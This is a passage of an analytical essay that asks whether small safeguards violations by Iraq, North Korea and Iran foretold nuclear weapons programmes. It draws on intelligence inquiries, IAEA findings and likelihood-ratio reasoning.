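The inspectors withdrew in December 1998, shortly before four days of American and British bombing, and Western agencies lost their best source of information. In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the American agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and some missiles that exceeded the UN range limit, and that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb before the end of the decade (summarised in National Security Archive, 2013). The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about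 the nuclear programme, finding no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive attempt to get a bomb.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the successor to UNSCOM. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq was giving them prompt access, even to Saddam Hussein's palaces. But Iraq still could not account for all the weapons material it had once possessed, including some anthrax.

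Iraq did violate Resolution 687, which limited its ballistic missiles to a range of 150 km. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that one type, the Al Samoud 2, had flown 183 km in a test. The extra 33 km gave Iraq no significant military advantage, and in March Iraq began destroying the missiles under UN supervision. The violation was also weak evidence of anything worse, because Iraq could lawfully build missiles with ranges just under the limit, and its engineers might overshoot whether or not the government had chemical or biological agents to put in the warheads.

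### What the Iraq Survey Group concluded

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its former leaders. Charles Duelfer, the group's second head, completed its main report in autumn 2004. He found that the 1991 war and later inspections had ended most of Iraq's secret programmes, and that Iraq had made no concerted effort to restart them. Saddam still wanted to restart them. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes an expectation that Iraq could rebuild its arsenal once its foreign relations returned to normal.

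Duelfer explained Saddam's conduct mainly by two conflicting aims. Saddam wanted UN sanctions to end, which required Iraq to show that it had disarmed. He also wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years, to believe that Iraq might still have weapons of mass destruction, and he thought the same belief would help keep order at home. Duelfer concluded that the government never resolved the contradiction. In June 2004 Saddam, by then a prisoner, told an FBI agent that fear of Iran had been a main reason for misleading the inspectors.

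Fear and confusion account for some of the other suspicious behaviour. Jervis, drawing on the Survey Group's work and a parallel study of captured records, reports that Iraqi scientists would not say what had happened to much of the missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared the reaction. Officials held back papers on the use of chemical weapons against Iran because they feared lawsuits. Saddam worried that unlimited inspections would help the United States find and kill him.

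Saddam also badly misjudged Washington, and by late 2002 he had persuaded himself that the United States would not attack. *The CIA misread Saddam*, a 2004 newspaper report in The Vindicator, describes Iraqi officials who thought until the end that they could strike a deal. It adds that Saddam believed the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he thought the CIA already knew the truth, he had less reason to go to great lengths to prove it.

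Saddam's explanation about Iran should not carry too much weight, because he knew his questioner was American and may have slanted his answers. Jervis finds the bluff hard to understand even in retrospect, since suspected weapons could not prevent an American attack and Iran was hardly eager for another war. Frightened scientists and badly informed officials could have produced many of the gaps in Iraq's declarations without anyone planning a bluff.

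### Where the inference failed

President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, which reported in March 2005 and found failings at every stage of the intelligence process. It criticised analysts for never considering that Saddam might have ended the banned programmes. The agencies had set up no team to challenge the prevailing view and had written no papers offering another explanation of Iraq's behaviour. They argued hard about particular pieces of evidence, but always assumed that the programmes still existed.

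Jervis criticises the agencies for treating Iraqi deception as a fact instead of a hypothesis. Analysts never asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing left to hide. The CIA wrote in one memo about biological weapons plants that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". Intercepted orders to clear military bases of traces of banned weapons sounded like a cover-up, though a government trying to comply might have given the same orders. When Saddam let the inspectors back in, the agencies thought this was partly because he was confident the inspectors would find nothing.

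The memo's reasoning cannot be right, because a search that finds nothing cannot make hidden weapons more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts are 90% sure a country has hidden weapons, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a round of inspections would miss such weapons half the time, while a country without weapons always passes. A round that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of one half, which lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1 and the probability to 82%. After four independent rounds, the probability would be 36%. Later rounds would add little evidence if a skilled hider could defeat every round in the same way.

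Analysts also relied on evidence that fitted either explanation. They cited Iraq's use of front companies to buy equipment, but under sanctions it bought ordinary goods that way too. The most important example was a purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes. A CIA analyst who had worked in the enrichment industry quickly concluded that they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and the analyst's superiors told policymakers before other agencies had studied the tubes. Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets. It had bought them in secret, which seemed incriminating, but UN rules barred it from importing them for either purpose.

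The case for biological weapons depended heavily on an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who invented a story about mobile laboratories for making biological agents. The only American who had met him came away doubtful. Analysts working on chemical weapons nevertheless raised their estimates partly because of his reports. They reasoned that a government making one kind of banned weapon was probably making others. Each finding therefore rested partly on the others, although they appeared to be independent confirmation.

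Analysts read this evidence in light of Iraq's past guilt. The CIA's reviewers wrote that once a party has proved to be an effective deceiver, that knowledge becomes "a heavy factor" in an analyst's calculations. They also judged that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate, and that their colleagues had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed. Saddam's record justified a high starting estimate. The mistake was to use that record again to interpret each new piece of evidence, and then to count the evidence as further support for the estimate. The missing anthrax, for example, came from a real programme that had already ended.

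British inquiries found similar faults. The Butler Review of 2004, which Jervis cites, called it odd that British intelligence had shown so little interest in reassessing its views when UNMOVIC found nothing. Britain had five main human sources on Iraqi weapons, none of whom claimed first-hand knowledge of the programmes. In 2016 the Chilcot inquiry concluded that British policy had rested on flawed intelligence that officials and ministers should have challenged.

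### Was the judgement reasonable at the time?

The WMD Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence and wrote that they were "simply wrong", though many critics think the agencies told their political leaders what they wanted to hear. Jervis largely agrees with the commission, and points out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had active programmes. American agencies also resisted heavy pressure to endorse the claim that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda.

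Jervis defends the main inference, that Iraq still had banned weapons programmes in 2003. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, had hidden a nuclear programme, and still had money, skilled staff and strong reasons to want such weapons. Nobody could see another good reason for Iraq to obstruct inspectors and risk a war it was bound to lose. Even opponents of the invasion did not suggest anything close to what the Iraq Survey Group later found, and Jervis doubts that anyone would have believed it. In his view, better analysts would still have wrongly concluded that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stockpile, but they should have been less certain and admitted how much they relied on its past behaviour.

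This defence is persuasive for chemical and biological weapons in the autumn of 2002, but weaker for the nuclear programme, the most alarming part of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, concluded that before 2002 the agencies had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile work, though they overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. The agencies' nuclear judgement then got worse, largely because of the tubes, even though Energy Department specialists were saying that the tubes were not meant for centrifuges. Those specialists still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and nobody pressed them to explain how it could do so without the tubes.

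The defence is even weaker for the last months before the war. Inspectors visited what American officials had considered a key biological weapons site and found nothing, and they saw the aluminium tubes being used as rocket parts. These inspections directly tested the two most important claims, yet the agencies did not revise their estimate. Jervis suspects that analysts stopped looking hard at the evidence once they realised that their governments had decided on war. When a CIA officer questioned the use of Curveball's story in a speech to the UN, a superior answered that the war was going to happen regardless of what Curveball had or had not said.

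The agencies' one fair reason for caution about the results was that the inspectors had not finished. The inspectors had time to follow up only about half of the British government's leads before they left Iraq in March 2003.

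## Did North Korea's first discrepancies foretell its bomb?

North Korea's dispute with the IAEA began in 1992, when it declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, about an eightieth of a significant quantity, and inspectors found signs that it had made more. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, and less than four years later it tested a nuclear weapon. No other case more strongly supports the idea that a small discrepancy can foretell a bomb. But the inspectors never learned how much plutonium was missing, and before its withdrawal North Korea left its plutonium plant idle for eight years under a deal with the United States.

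### Seven years to a first declaration

In April 1984 CIA analysts concluded that a reactor under construction at Yongbyon would be able to produce significant amounts of weapons-grade plutonium. The Soviet Union was negotiating to sell North Korea power reactors, and the United States urged it to insist that North Korea join the NPT first. North Korea joined on 12 December 1985. Froscher (2019), a former CIA analyst, recounts in *North Korea's Nuclear Program* that the agency took joining as a sign of peaceful intent. Its analysts thought a government was unlikely to put a mainly military reactor at a known research centre and then agree to open it to inspectors.

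New members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but the IAEA sent North Korea the wrong documents and had to allow another 18 months. The second deadline passed in December 1988 without an agreement. North Korea was meanwhile setting political conditions, such as inspections of American bases in South Korea. In late 1991 the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from the South, and the two Koreas promised not to possess plants for enriching uranium or for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). The safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992. In *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, Fischer (1997) counts this as nearly five years late.

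The delay was a clear breach but weak evidence of a weapons programme, because a government bargaining over its security might have stalled in the same way. It mattered more because it left inspectors to reconstruct six years of the reactor's history, back to its start in 1986, from official statements and whatever traces remained.

On 4 May 1992 North Korea declared the reactor, two much larger ones under construction, and a 180-metre-long "Radiochemical Laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. It said staff had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods. Officials also said scientists had separated a few grams in 1975 from the fuel of a Soviet-supplied research reactor.

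North Korea had already broken an earlier safeguards agreement, which had covered the research reactor since 1977. Those violations, from the 1970s and 1980s, could not have served as an early warning because, according to UNIDIR, they came to light only in 1993, while inspectors were investigating the new declaration.

### What the samples showed

Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes how the IAEA tested the claim of a single separation. One method was to date the plutonium. Reactor plutonium contains the isotope plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After *t* years, the ratio of the two is:

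americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled freshly purified plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium, so inspectors could use the ratio of the two to estimate when the plutonium had been separated. For every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, there are about 5 atoms of americium after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. The residue indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

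The inspectors also compared the declared plutonium with the waste. If both had come from the same fuel rods, they would have contained the same proportions of plutonium isotopes, but the share of plutonium-240 differed. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that did not match (IAEA 1993). There should therefore have been more plutonium and more waste somewhere. The measurements also suggested that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, and so had contained more plutonium.

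None of these tests could show how much plutonium was missing. A speck of residue has the same americium ratio whether the glove box once held ten grams or ten kilograms. The inspectors considered whether North Korea had reprocessed more fuel from its small research reactor than it admitted, which would have yielded at most a few tens of extra grams, or had taken many more rods from the larger Yongbyon reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms.

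These possibilities were far apart by Albright's estimates. He calculated from the isotopes in the samples that each tonne of fuel held 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium. The declared plutonium would have required about 450 kg of fuel, or some 70 rods, while the whole core weighed about 50 tonnes. The reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, perhaps long enough to unload between half and all of the core. That much fuel would have contained 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

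North Korea insisted that almost all the original fuel was still in the reactor. It said that waste from 1975 had mixed with newer waste and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven irradiation inside the core, but it produced few operating records. Some American and IAEA officials thought these answers might explain a few of the inconsistencies, though not the glove-box measurements.

### The two waste sites

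The volume of waste could show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 100 grams would leave 20 cubic metres and 10 kg would leave 2,000.

American satellite photographs showed two probable waste stores at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared. One was an outdoor site that resembled a waste store at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Workers had covered the Yongbyon site with earth and planted trees and shrubs on it. The other was a two-storey building about 150 metres from the reprocessing plant. Trenches, apparently for pipes, had once connected the building to the plant. Workers had since banked earth around its lower storey. IAEA officials visited the building in September 1992, before they had the photographs, and saw a one-storey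 building with military equipment inside.

When the IAEA asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused. It said the sites were military and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, the first the IAEA had ever sought at an undeclared site. The Board backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March, during a large American and South Korean military exercise, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

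The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April. According to the IAEA, the violation was North Korea's continuing refusal to allow access. The Board did not find that North Korea had kilograms of undeclared plutonium.

After the United States agreed to talks, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it was due to take effect. It still restricted inspections, and the IAEA reported that safeguards had "further deteriorated" by December.

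The reactor could still have settled the matter. Before staff unloaded it in 1994, the IAEA asked to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions in the core. The rods would have shown the effects of eight years in the reactor if they were original, but only five if they were replacements from 1989. North Korea began unloading in May without letting the inspectors choose any. It offered them samples from the storage pond later, when nobody could tell where in the core a rod had been. Staff worked around the clock with a new, faster machine, and on 2 June the IAEA said it could no longer select the rods it needed.

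Yet North Korea let inspectors keep monitoring the unloaded fuel, which Albright estimated held 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8 kg. It had destroyed the best remaining evidence about its past plutonium production, but it left more plutonium under observation than it was suspected of hiding. A government hiding a few kilograms might have done this, and so might one that wanted others to keep believing it had them.

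### A deal that postponed the question

The United States began to seek UN sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and the country's leader, Kim Il Sung, offered to freeze the nuclear programme. Kim died in July, but the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. It would also arrange for 500,000 tonnes of heavy oil a year in the meantime. North Korea did not have to resolve the questions about its 1992 declaration until much of the reactor project was complete, which Fischer expected to take at least five to seven years.

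The freeze held at Yongbyon. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) confirms that the plant did no reprocessing between 1994 and 2002. But *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) points out that the deal kept inspectors almost entirely to Yongbyon, so they could not search for secret work elsewhere.

American intelligence agencies searched, and at first they raised a false alarm. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged that an underground complex at Kumchang-ri was a copy of the Yongbyon plutonium facilities. North Korea let Americans visit in May 1999 in return for food aid, and the visitors found no reactor or reprocessing plant. Five years earlier the DIA's director had told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons programme whatever it signed. Froscher thinks this conviction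 probably contributed to the mistake.

The evidence of uranium enrichment was better. By the late 1990s American officials had signs that North Korea was getting centrifuge technology from Pakistan. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001 and was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year by mid-decade. That forecast was uncertain, but in 2010 North Korea showed foreign visitors a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges and said that construction had begun in 2009.

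The American envoy James Kelly raised the enrichment programme in Pyongyang in October 2002. North Korean officials denied it, seemed to admit it the next day, and later disputed the American account. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it required North Korea to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that banned it.

In November the United States and its partners announced an end to the oil shipments. North Korea lifted the freeze on 12 December, broke the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors by the end of the month. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General*, written as the monitoring collapsed, recorded that the agency still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration.

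North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the stored fuel by the end of June, which would have given it enough plutonium for four or five weapons. In October it announced that the plutonium was for a nuclear deterrent. American air samples confirmed its first nuclear test in October 2006, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program*. Hecker and Serbin's *Hinge Points* describes its sixth test, on 3 September 2017.

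North Korea probably had several dozen warheads by 2026, though no inspectors have worked there since April 2009. A new reactor that started at Yongbyon in October 2023 could produce more plutonium, as well as tritium, a gas that makes warheads more powerful, according to *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (Park and Glaser, 2024).

### Which was the better warning, the discrepancy or the refusal?

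Blix told the Security Council that errors in a state's reports were common and that closer investigation usually cleared them up, as it had for some of North Korea's. An ordinary inconsistency therefore has a low likelihood ratio. The glove-box dates were more serious, since a plant's operators are unlikely to forget in 1992 that they separated plutonium in 1991. The dates were good evidence that North Korea had hidden plutonium, but they didn't show whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

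The refusal helped distinguish between these possibilities. A government with only a few undeclared grams could have opened the waste sites, accepted some embarrassment and ended the crisis. North Korea instead risked sanctions and possibly war. Fischer writes that rejecting the special inspection "deepened suspicions", and Peh and Park also consider early refusals to cooperate concerning.

But North Korea had another reason to refuse. Peh and Park cite the historian Radchenko, who argues that Kim Il Sung wanted to sell compliance "at as high a price as possible". Kim had sought direct talks with the United States for years, and he got them by threatening to leave the NPT. If North Korea had only grams of plutonium, opening the sites would have shown that it had little to bargain with. Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors had likewise made Iraq look more dangerous than it was.

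Bargaining explains the camouflage less well. Workers had disguised the two sites before the IAEA asked to take samples there, and a government can hardly bargain over access to a place that nobody knows about. But the camouflage did not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Analysts linked the outdoor site to the research reactor, so waste there might have indicated only tens of grams. The building beside the reprocessing plant was more likely to hold evidence of kilograms.

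North Korea's refusal was informative largely because of the discrepancy. Most governments would keep foreign inspectors out of a military building, and the IAEA would have had little reason to ask without the samples. But the samples had shown that North Korea's declaration was wrong, and the inspection it refused was the only check that could have shown how large the error was.

### Was the bomb already the aim in 1992?

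Albright wrote in 1994 that few people doubted North Korea had intended to make large quantities of plutonium for weapons. The DIA was more certain, and expected the effort to continue under any agreement. There was evidence for this view before the first inspection. The reactor was well suited to making weapons-grade plutonium, North Korea had started on a large reprocessing plant by about 1987, and intelligence reports described tests of high explosives, which a plutonium bomb needs. If this view is correct, the discrepancy of 1992 was a sign of a major defection already under way.

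American analysts began writing about a "nuclear weapons program" in December 1991, five months before any inspector arrived. Froscher finds no new technical evidence in the declassified record to explain the change, and suspects that shifting assumptions after the Cold War played a part. He also shows that most of the technical signs had a civilian explanation. The North Korean reactor's fuel corrodes in ordinary storage ponds, so any operator would eventually have had to reprocess it. The reactor also resembled a British one that had produced both electricity and plutonium for bombs.

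Others think the outcome was still open. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argues that the United States tried to coerce North Korea for nearly three years and failed, then tried cooperation and succeeded. Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist who has visited Yongbyon, believes North Korea was developing weapons while also seeking a better relationship with the United States in return for limits on them. On this account, the collapse of the Agreed Framework changed the outcome.

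Both governments had let the deal deteriorate before 2002. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, the reactors fell far behind schedule, and North Korea complained that the promised economic and diplomatic benefits were slow or missing. Froscher lists these problems but puts most of the blame on North Korea's continued belligerence.

The eight-year freeze is the best evidence that the outcome was open. By Albright's estimate, the plant could have reprocessed the fuel unloaded in 1994 in as little as three and a half months. A government that wanted as many bombs as possible, as soon as possible, would hardly have left that fuel in storage until 2003. But North Korea could have waited if it already had enough hidden plutonium for a bomb or two, especially while it worked on enrichment. The IAEA also judged that the uranium in a cylinder of gas Libya received in 2001 had very probably come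 from North Korea, which suggests more undeclared work during the freeze.

North Korea probably meant to keep a route to the bomb under any agreement, but that does not show it would have tested one if the promised reactors had arrived on time. Its bomb also did not depend on the disputed plutonium. Even if it had opened both waste sites in 1993 and proved that only grams were missing, it would still have had the fuel it unloaded in 1994 and a plant to reprocess it. The IAEA still listed the 1992 discrepancies as unresolved in 2011.

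## Were Iran's breaches a path to a weapon or a means of bargaining?

North Korea lifted its nuclear freeze after the United States and its partners stopped shipping it oil, and later tested a bomb. Iran also accepted limits under a deal, but the United States left it in 2018 while Iran was still complying. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026. In early December 2026, Iran was still a member of the NPT, and nobody had shown that it had built a nuclear weapon.

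Iran's breaches changed in character over the years. Until 2003 it hid a wide range of nuclear work from the IAEA, and American intelligence agencies believe it had a weapons programme at the time. In 2016 it twice held slightly more heavy water than the deal allowed. From July 2019 it broke the deal's main limits one after another, usually announcing each step.

### Hidden work and the finding of 2005

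In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, and IAEA inspectors visited them in February 2003. The US Congressional Research Service report *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) lists what the IAEA learned that year. Iran had imported uranium without reporting it and used some of it to test centrifuges. It had also enriched uranium with lasers, separated plutonium, and failed to declare several of the laboratories involved.

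South Korea's unreported enrichment was a similar breach on a tiny scale. Iran's breaches were more worrying because so many of them contributed to the same capability. Iran was also building a large enrichment plant at Natanz and planned a reactor at Arak whose used fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons.

In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA's Board refrained from reporting it to the UN Security Council. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September and reported it to the Council the following February. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had reported that Iran was correcting the breaches, but the Board cited Iran's history of concealment and the resulting lack of confidence in its intentions.

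American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iranian military bodies had worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until autumn 2003, then stopped. They attributed the halt mainly to the pressure that followed the exposure of Iran's secret work. In December 2015 the IAEA also concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort related to nuclear weapons before the end of 2003. It found that some activities had continued afterwards, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. Iran denies ever working on nuclear weapons.

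If the American agencies are right, Iran had already committed a major defection before inspectors found the smaller breaches. In that case, the unreported experiments were evidence of an existing weapons programme, as the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak was in the Soviet Union. They were a poor basis for predicting what Iran did next, because it apparently halted the weapons work about a year after the exile group's revelations.

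Iran continued to hide nuclear work after 2003. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it would no longer apply modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran went back to an older rule that required the information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived at the facility. In September 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant at Fordow that it had been building in secret, and argued that the older rule had allowed it to wait.

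Iran's safeguards agreement does not let it change reporting deadlines on its own. The IAEA Board called Iran's silence about Fordow inconsistent with its obligations, but made no new non-compliance finding. Changing the deadline was a seemingly minor violation that gave Iran a legal excuse for hiding an entire enrichment plant. Fordow is the strongest evidence from the years after 2003 that Iran wanted a secret route to a bomb, although a government that feared air strikes might also have built a plant underground and kept it secret.

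### A little too much heavy water

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for sanctions relief, it accepted much tighter limits than the NPT imposes. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. At 3.67%, that much gas contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. Iran also disabled the core of the Arak reactor and resumed applying the Additional Protocol.

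The deal limited Iran to 130 tonnes of heavy water, which a reactor like the one at Arak needs to run on natural uranium. Inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes in February 2016 and 130.1 tonnes that November. Both times Iran shipped some abroad and went back below the limit. The wording of the limit was open to dispute, because the deal described 130 tonnes as an estimate of Iran's needs and required Iran to offer any surplus for export.

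A state with no plan to defect could easily have exceeded the heavy water limit twice if it kept producing heavy water and storing it just below the limit. Iran's two breaches were therefore about as likely from such a state as from one planning to defect, which means the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The surplus also had no military use while the reactor lacked a working core.

The Congressional Research Service notes that, according to official reports, Iran met its obligations until July 2019. President Donald Trump had abandoned the deal on 8 May 2018 to restore sanctions, so Iran kept complying for fourteen months after the American withdrawal. That withdrawal explains Iran's later breaches much better than its earlier heavy-water surplus of less than 1% does. The breaches are therefore weak evidence that the surplus was the start of a slide.

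### Announced breaches from July 2019

Exactly a year after Trump's announcement, Iranian President Hassan Rouhani said Iran would reduce its compliance. He cited paragraph 26 of the deal, which records Iran's position that it could respond to renewed sanctions by ceasing to perform its commitments "in whole or in part". The US government has stated that the text allows this, but Britain, France and Germany reject the argument. The deal was a political agreement and not a treaty, so enriching beyond its limits did not by itself violate the NPT.

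| Date | Step | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Stockpile passed 300 kg; enrichment rose to about 4.5% | Washington tightened sanctions on Iranian oil |
| January 2020 | Iran dropped the limit on centrifuge numbers | An American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Enrichment to 20% | Assassins killed the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
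| February 2021 | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the deal's extra monitoring | A deadline that parliament had set for sanctions relief expired |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to 60% | Sabotage damaged the Natanz plant |
| June 2022 | The IAEA removed its extra cameras at Iran's request | The Board passed a critical resolution |
| November 2024 | Iran started up several thousand advanced centrifuges | The Board passed another critical resolution |

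The timing suggests that Iran was retaliating. Sabotage at Natanz did not create a new civilian need for uranium enriched to 60%, but it did give the government a reason to show that such attacks would have consequences. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because hostile incidents were so frequent in these years that a government with a fixed plan could always have found one to justify its next step.

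The openness of Iran's breaches is better evidence of bargaining than their timing is. A government that wants concessions for its nuclear progress has to let its rivals see it, which would spoil any plan to surprise them with a bomb. Iran gave the IAEA eight days' written notice before it cut back monitoring in February 2021. Until then, inspectors could verify most of what it was doing, and in November 2020 they reported no change in its cooperation.

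Iran could also undo many of its breaches by diluting its uranium, sending it abroad or switching off centrifuges. It produced some uranium metal, which has an important use in weapons, and then stopped. But it could not undo what its engineers had learned about advanced centrifuges. The IAEA also lost track of how many centrifuges Iran made after February 2021, and its head, Rafael Grossi, reports that inspectors cannot reconstruct this record. Uncounted centrifuges would make it easier for Iran to equip a hidden plant.

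Iran did not announce every change it made. In early 2023 Grossi reported that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges at Fordow differently from what it had declared, and inspectors found uranium particles there enriched to 83.7%. Iran accepted more frequent inspections, and the IAEA resolved its questions about the particles.

### Why open steps still brought a bomb closer

About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Centrifuges enrich uranium by removing the other atoms. If no uranium-235 is lost, a batch of 1,000 atoms shrinks to about 190 at 3.67% enrichment, 35 at 20%, 12 at 60% and 8 at 90%, the usual level for weapons. At 60%, centrifuges have already removed 988 of the 992 atoms they must remove to reach 90%. The work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but the step from 60% to 90% takes by far the least.

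The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which Grossi sent to the Board in June, estimates that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, nearly 49 times the deal's limit. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60%. That portion contained as much as 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Grossi has said it could make up to ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

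In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Iran could probably produce enough material for a bomb in one or two weeks, compared with at least a year under the deal. Turning the material into a working weapon would have taken longer. Still, even if Iran had built the stockpile only to bargain with, it could have changed its mind and produced enough material for a bomb much faster than in 2018.

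The stockpile's danger also made it useful in negotiations, because other governments would have offered little to remove uranium that brought Iran no closer to a bomb. The steps after 2019 were therefore weak evidence of whether Iran's government wanted sanctions relief or a weapon, even though they greatly increased its ability to build one. Iran may also have wanted both, accumulating the means to build a bomb while it waited to see what it could get for giving them up.

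### The finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for a second time, because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. From 2019 the IAEA had reported traces of processed uranium at three places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. Although Iran explained the traces at one of them in 2023, the Board still found its cooperation inadequate. The finding did not concern Iran's enrichment to 60%, which Iran had declared. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, and invoked the clause it had used against North Korea in 1993.

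ABC News reported that Western officials suspect the uranium traces came from the weapons programme Iran had before 2003. If so, the traces are evidence about decisions made more than twenty years ago. Iran's handling of the investigation is more recent evidence. Grossi said that Iran had tried to "sanitize" the places under investigation and had often either not answered questions or given answers that were not technically credible.

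In February 2024 Iran corrected its accounts for some uranium from a laboratory, which settled a discrepancy, but it withdrew the correction eight months later. The corrected figures had implied that Iran under-reported the laboratory's uranium in 2003 and 2004, and an American ambassador asked whether some uranium metal was still missing. Iran may have been hiding material it meant to use. It may also have been protecting its claim that it never had a weapons programme, which an honest account of the old work would probably have contradicted.

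Iran answered the Board's finding the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" and better centrifuges for Fordow. The IAEA planned to visit the new plant, at Isfahan, on 13 June, but cancelled after Israel began bombing Iran that day.

### War and the loss of inspection

American aircraft joined the attacks on 22 June 2025 and struck three nuclear facilities. The fighting ended two days later with Iran's three working enrichment plants badly damaged. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September. By then Britain, France and Germany had started "snapback", a mechanism in the 2015 deal for restoring UN sanctions, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. When the Board passed another resolution on 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement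 void.

Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran. In June, Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions. But the two countries were exchanging strikes again by September.

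The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto any Council action, opposed the decision (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). By November large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but there was no peace agreement. Murphy reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

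The 440.9 kg of uranium remains unaccounted for. The IAEA does not know where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's growing concern about the plant.

### What Iran's conduct since the attacks can show

Iranian officials blame the attacks for the loss of inspection. In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei argues that the attacks also caused the alleged non-compliance. The attacks cannot explain the Board's June 2025 finding, which came the day before the bombing began and covered failures going back to 2019. His argument is more reasonable as a defence of Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites, because inspectors' reports on them might help an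 attacker choose new targets.

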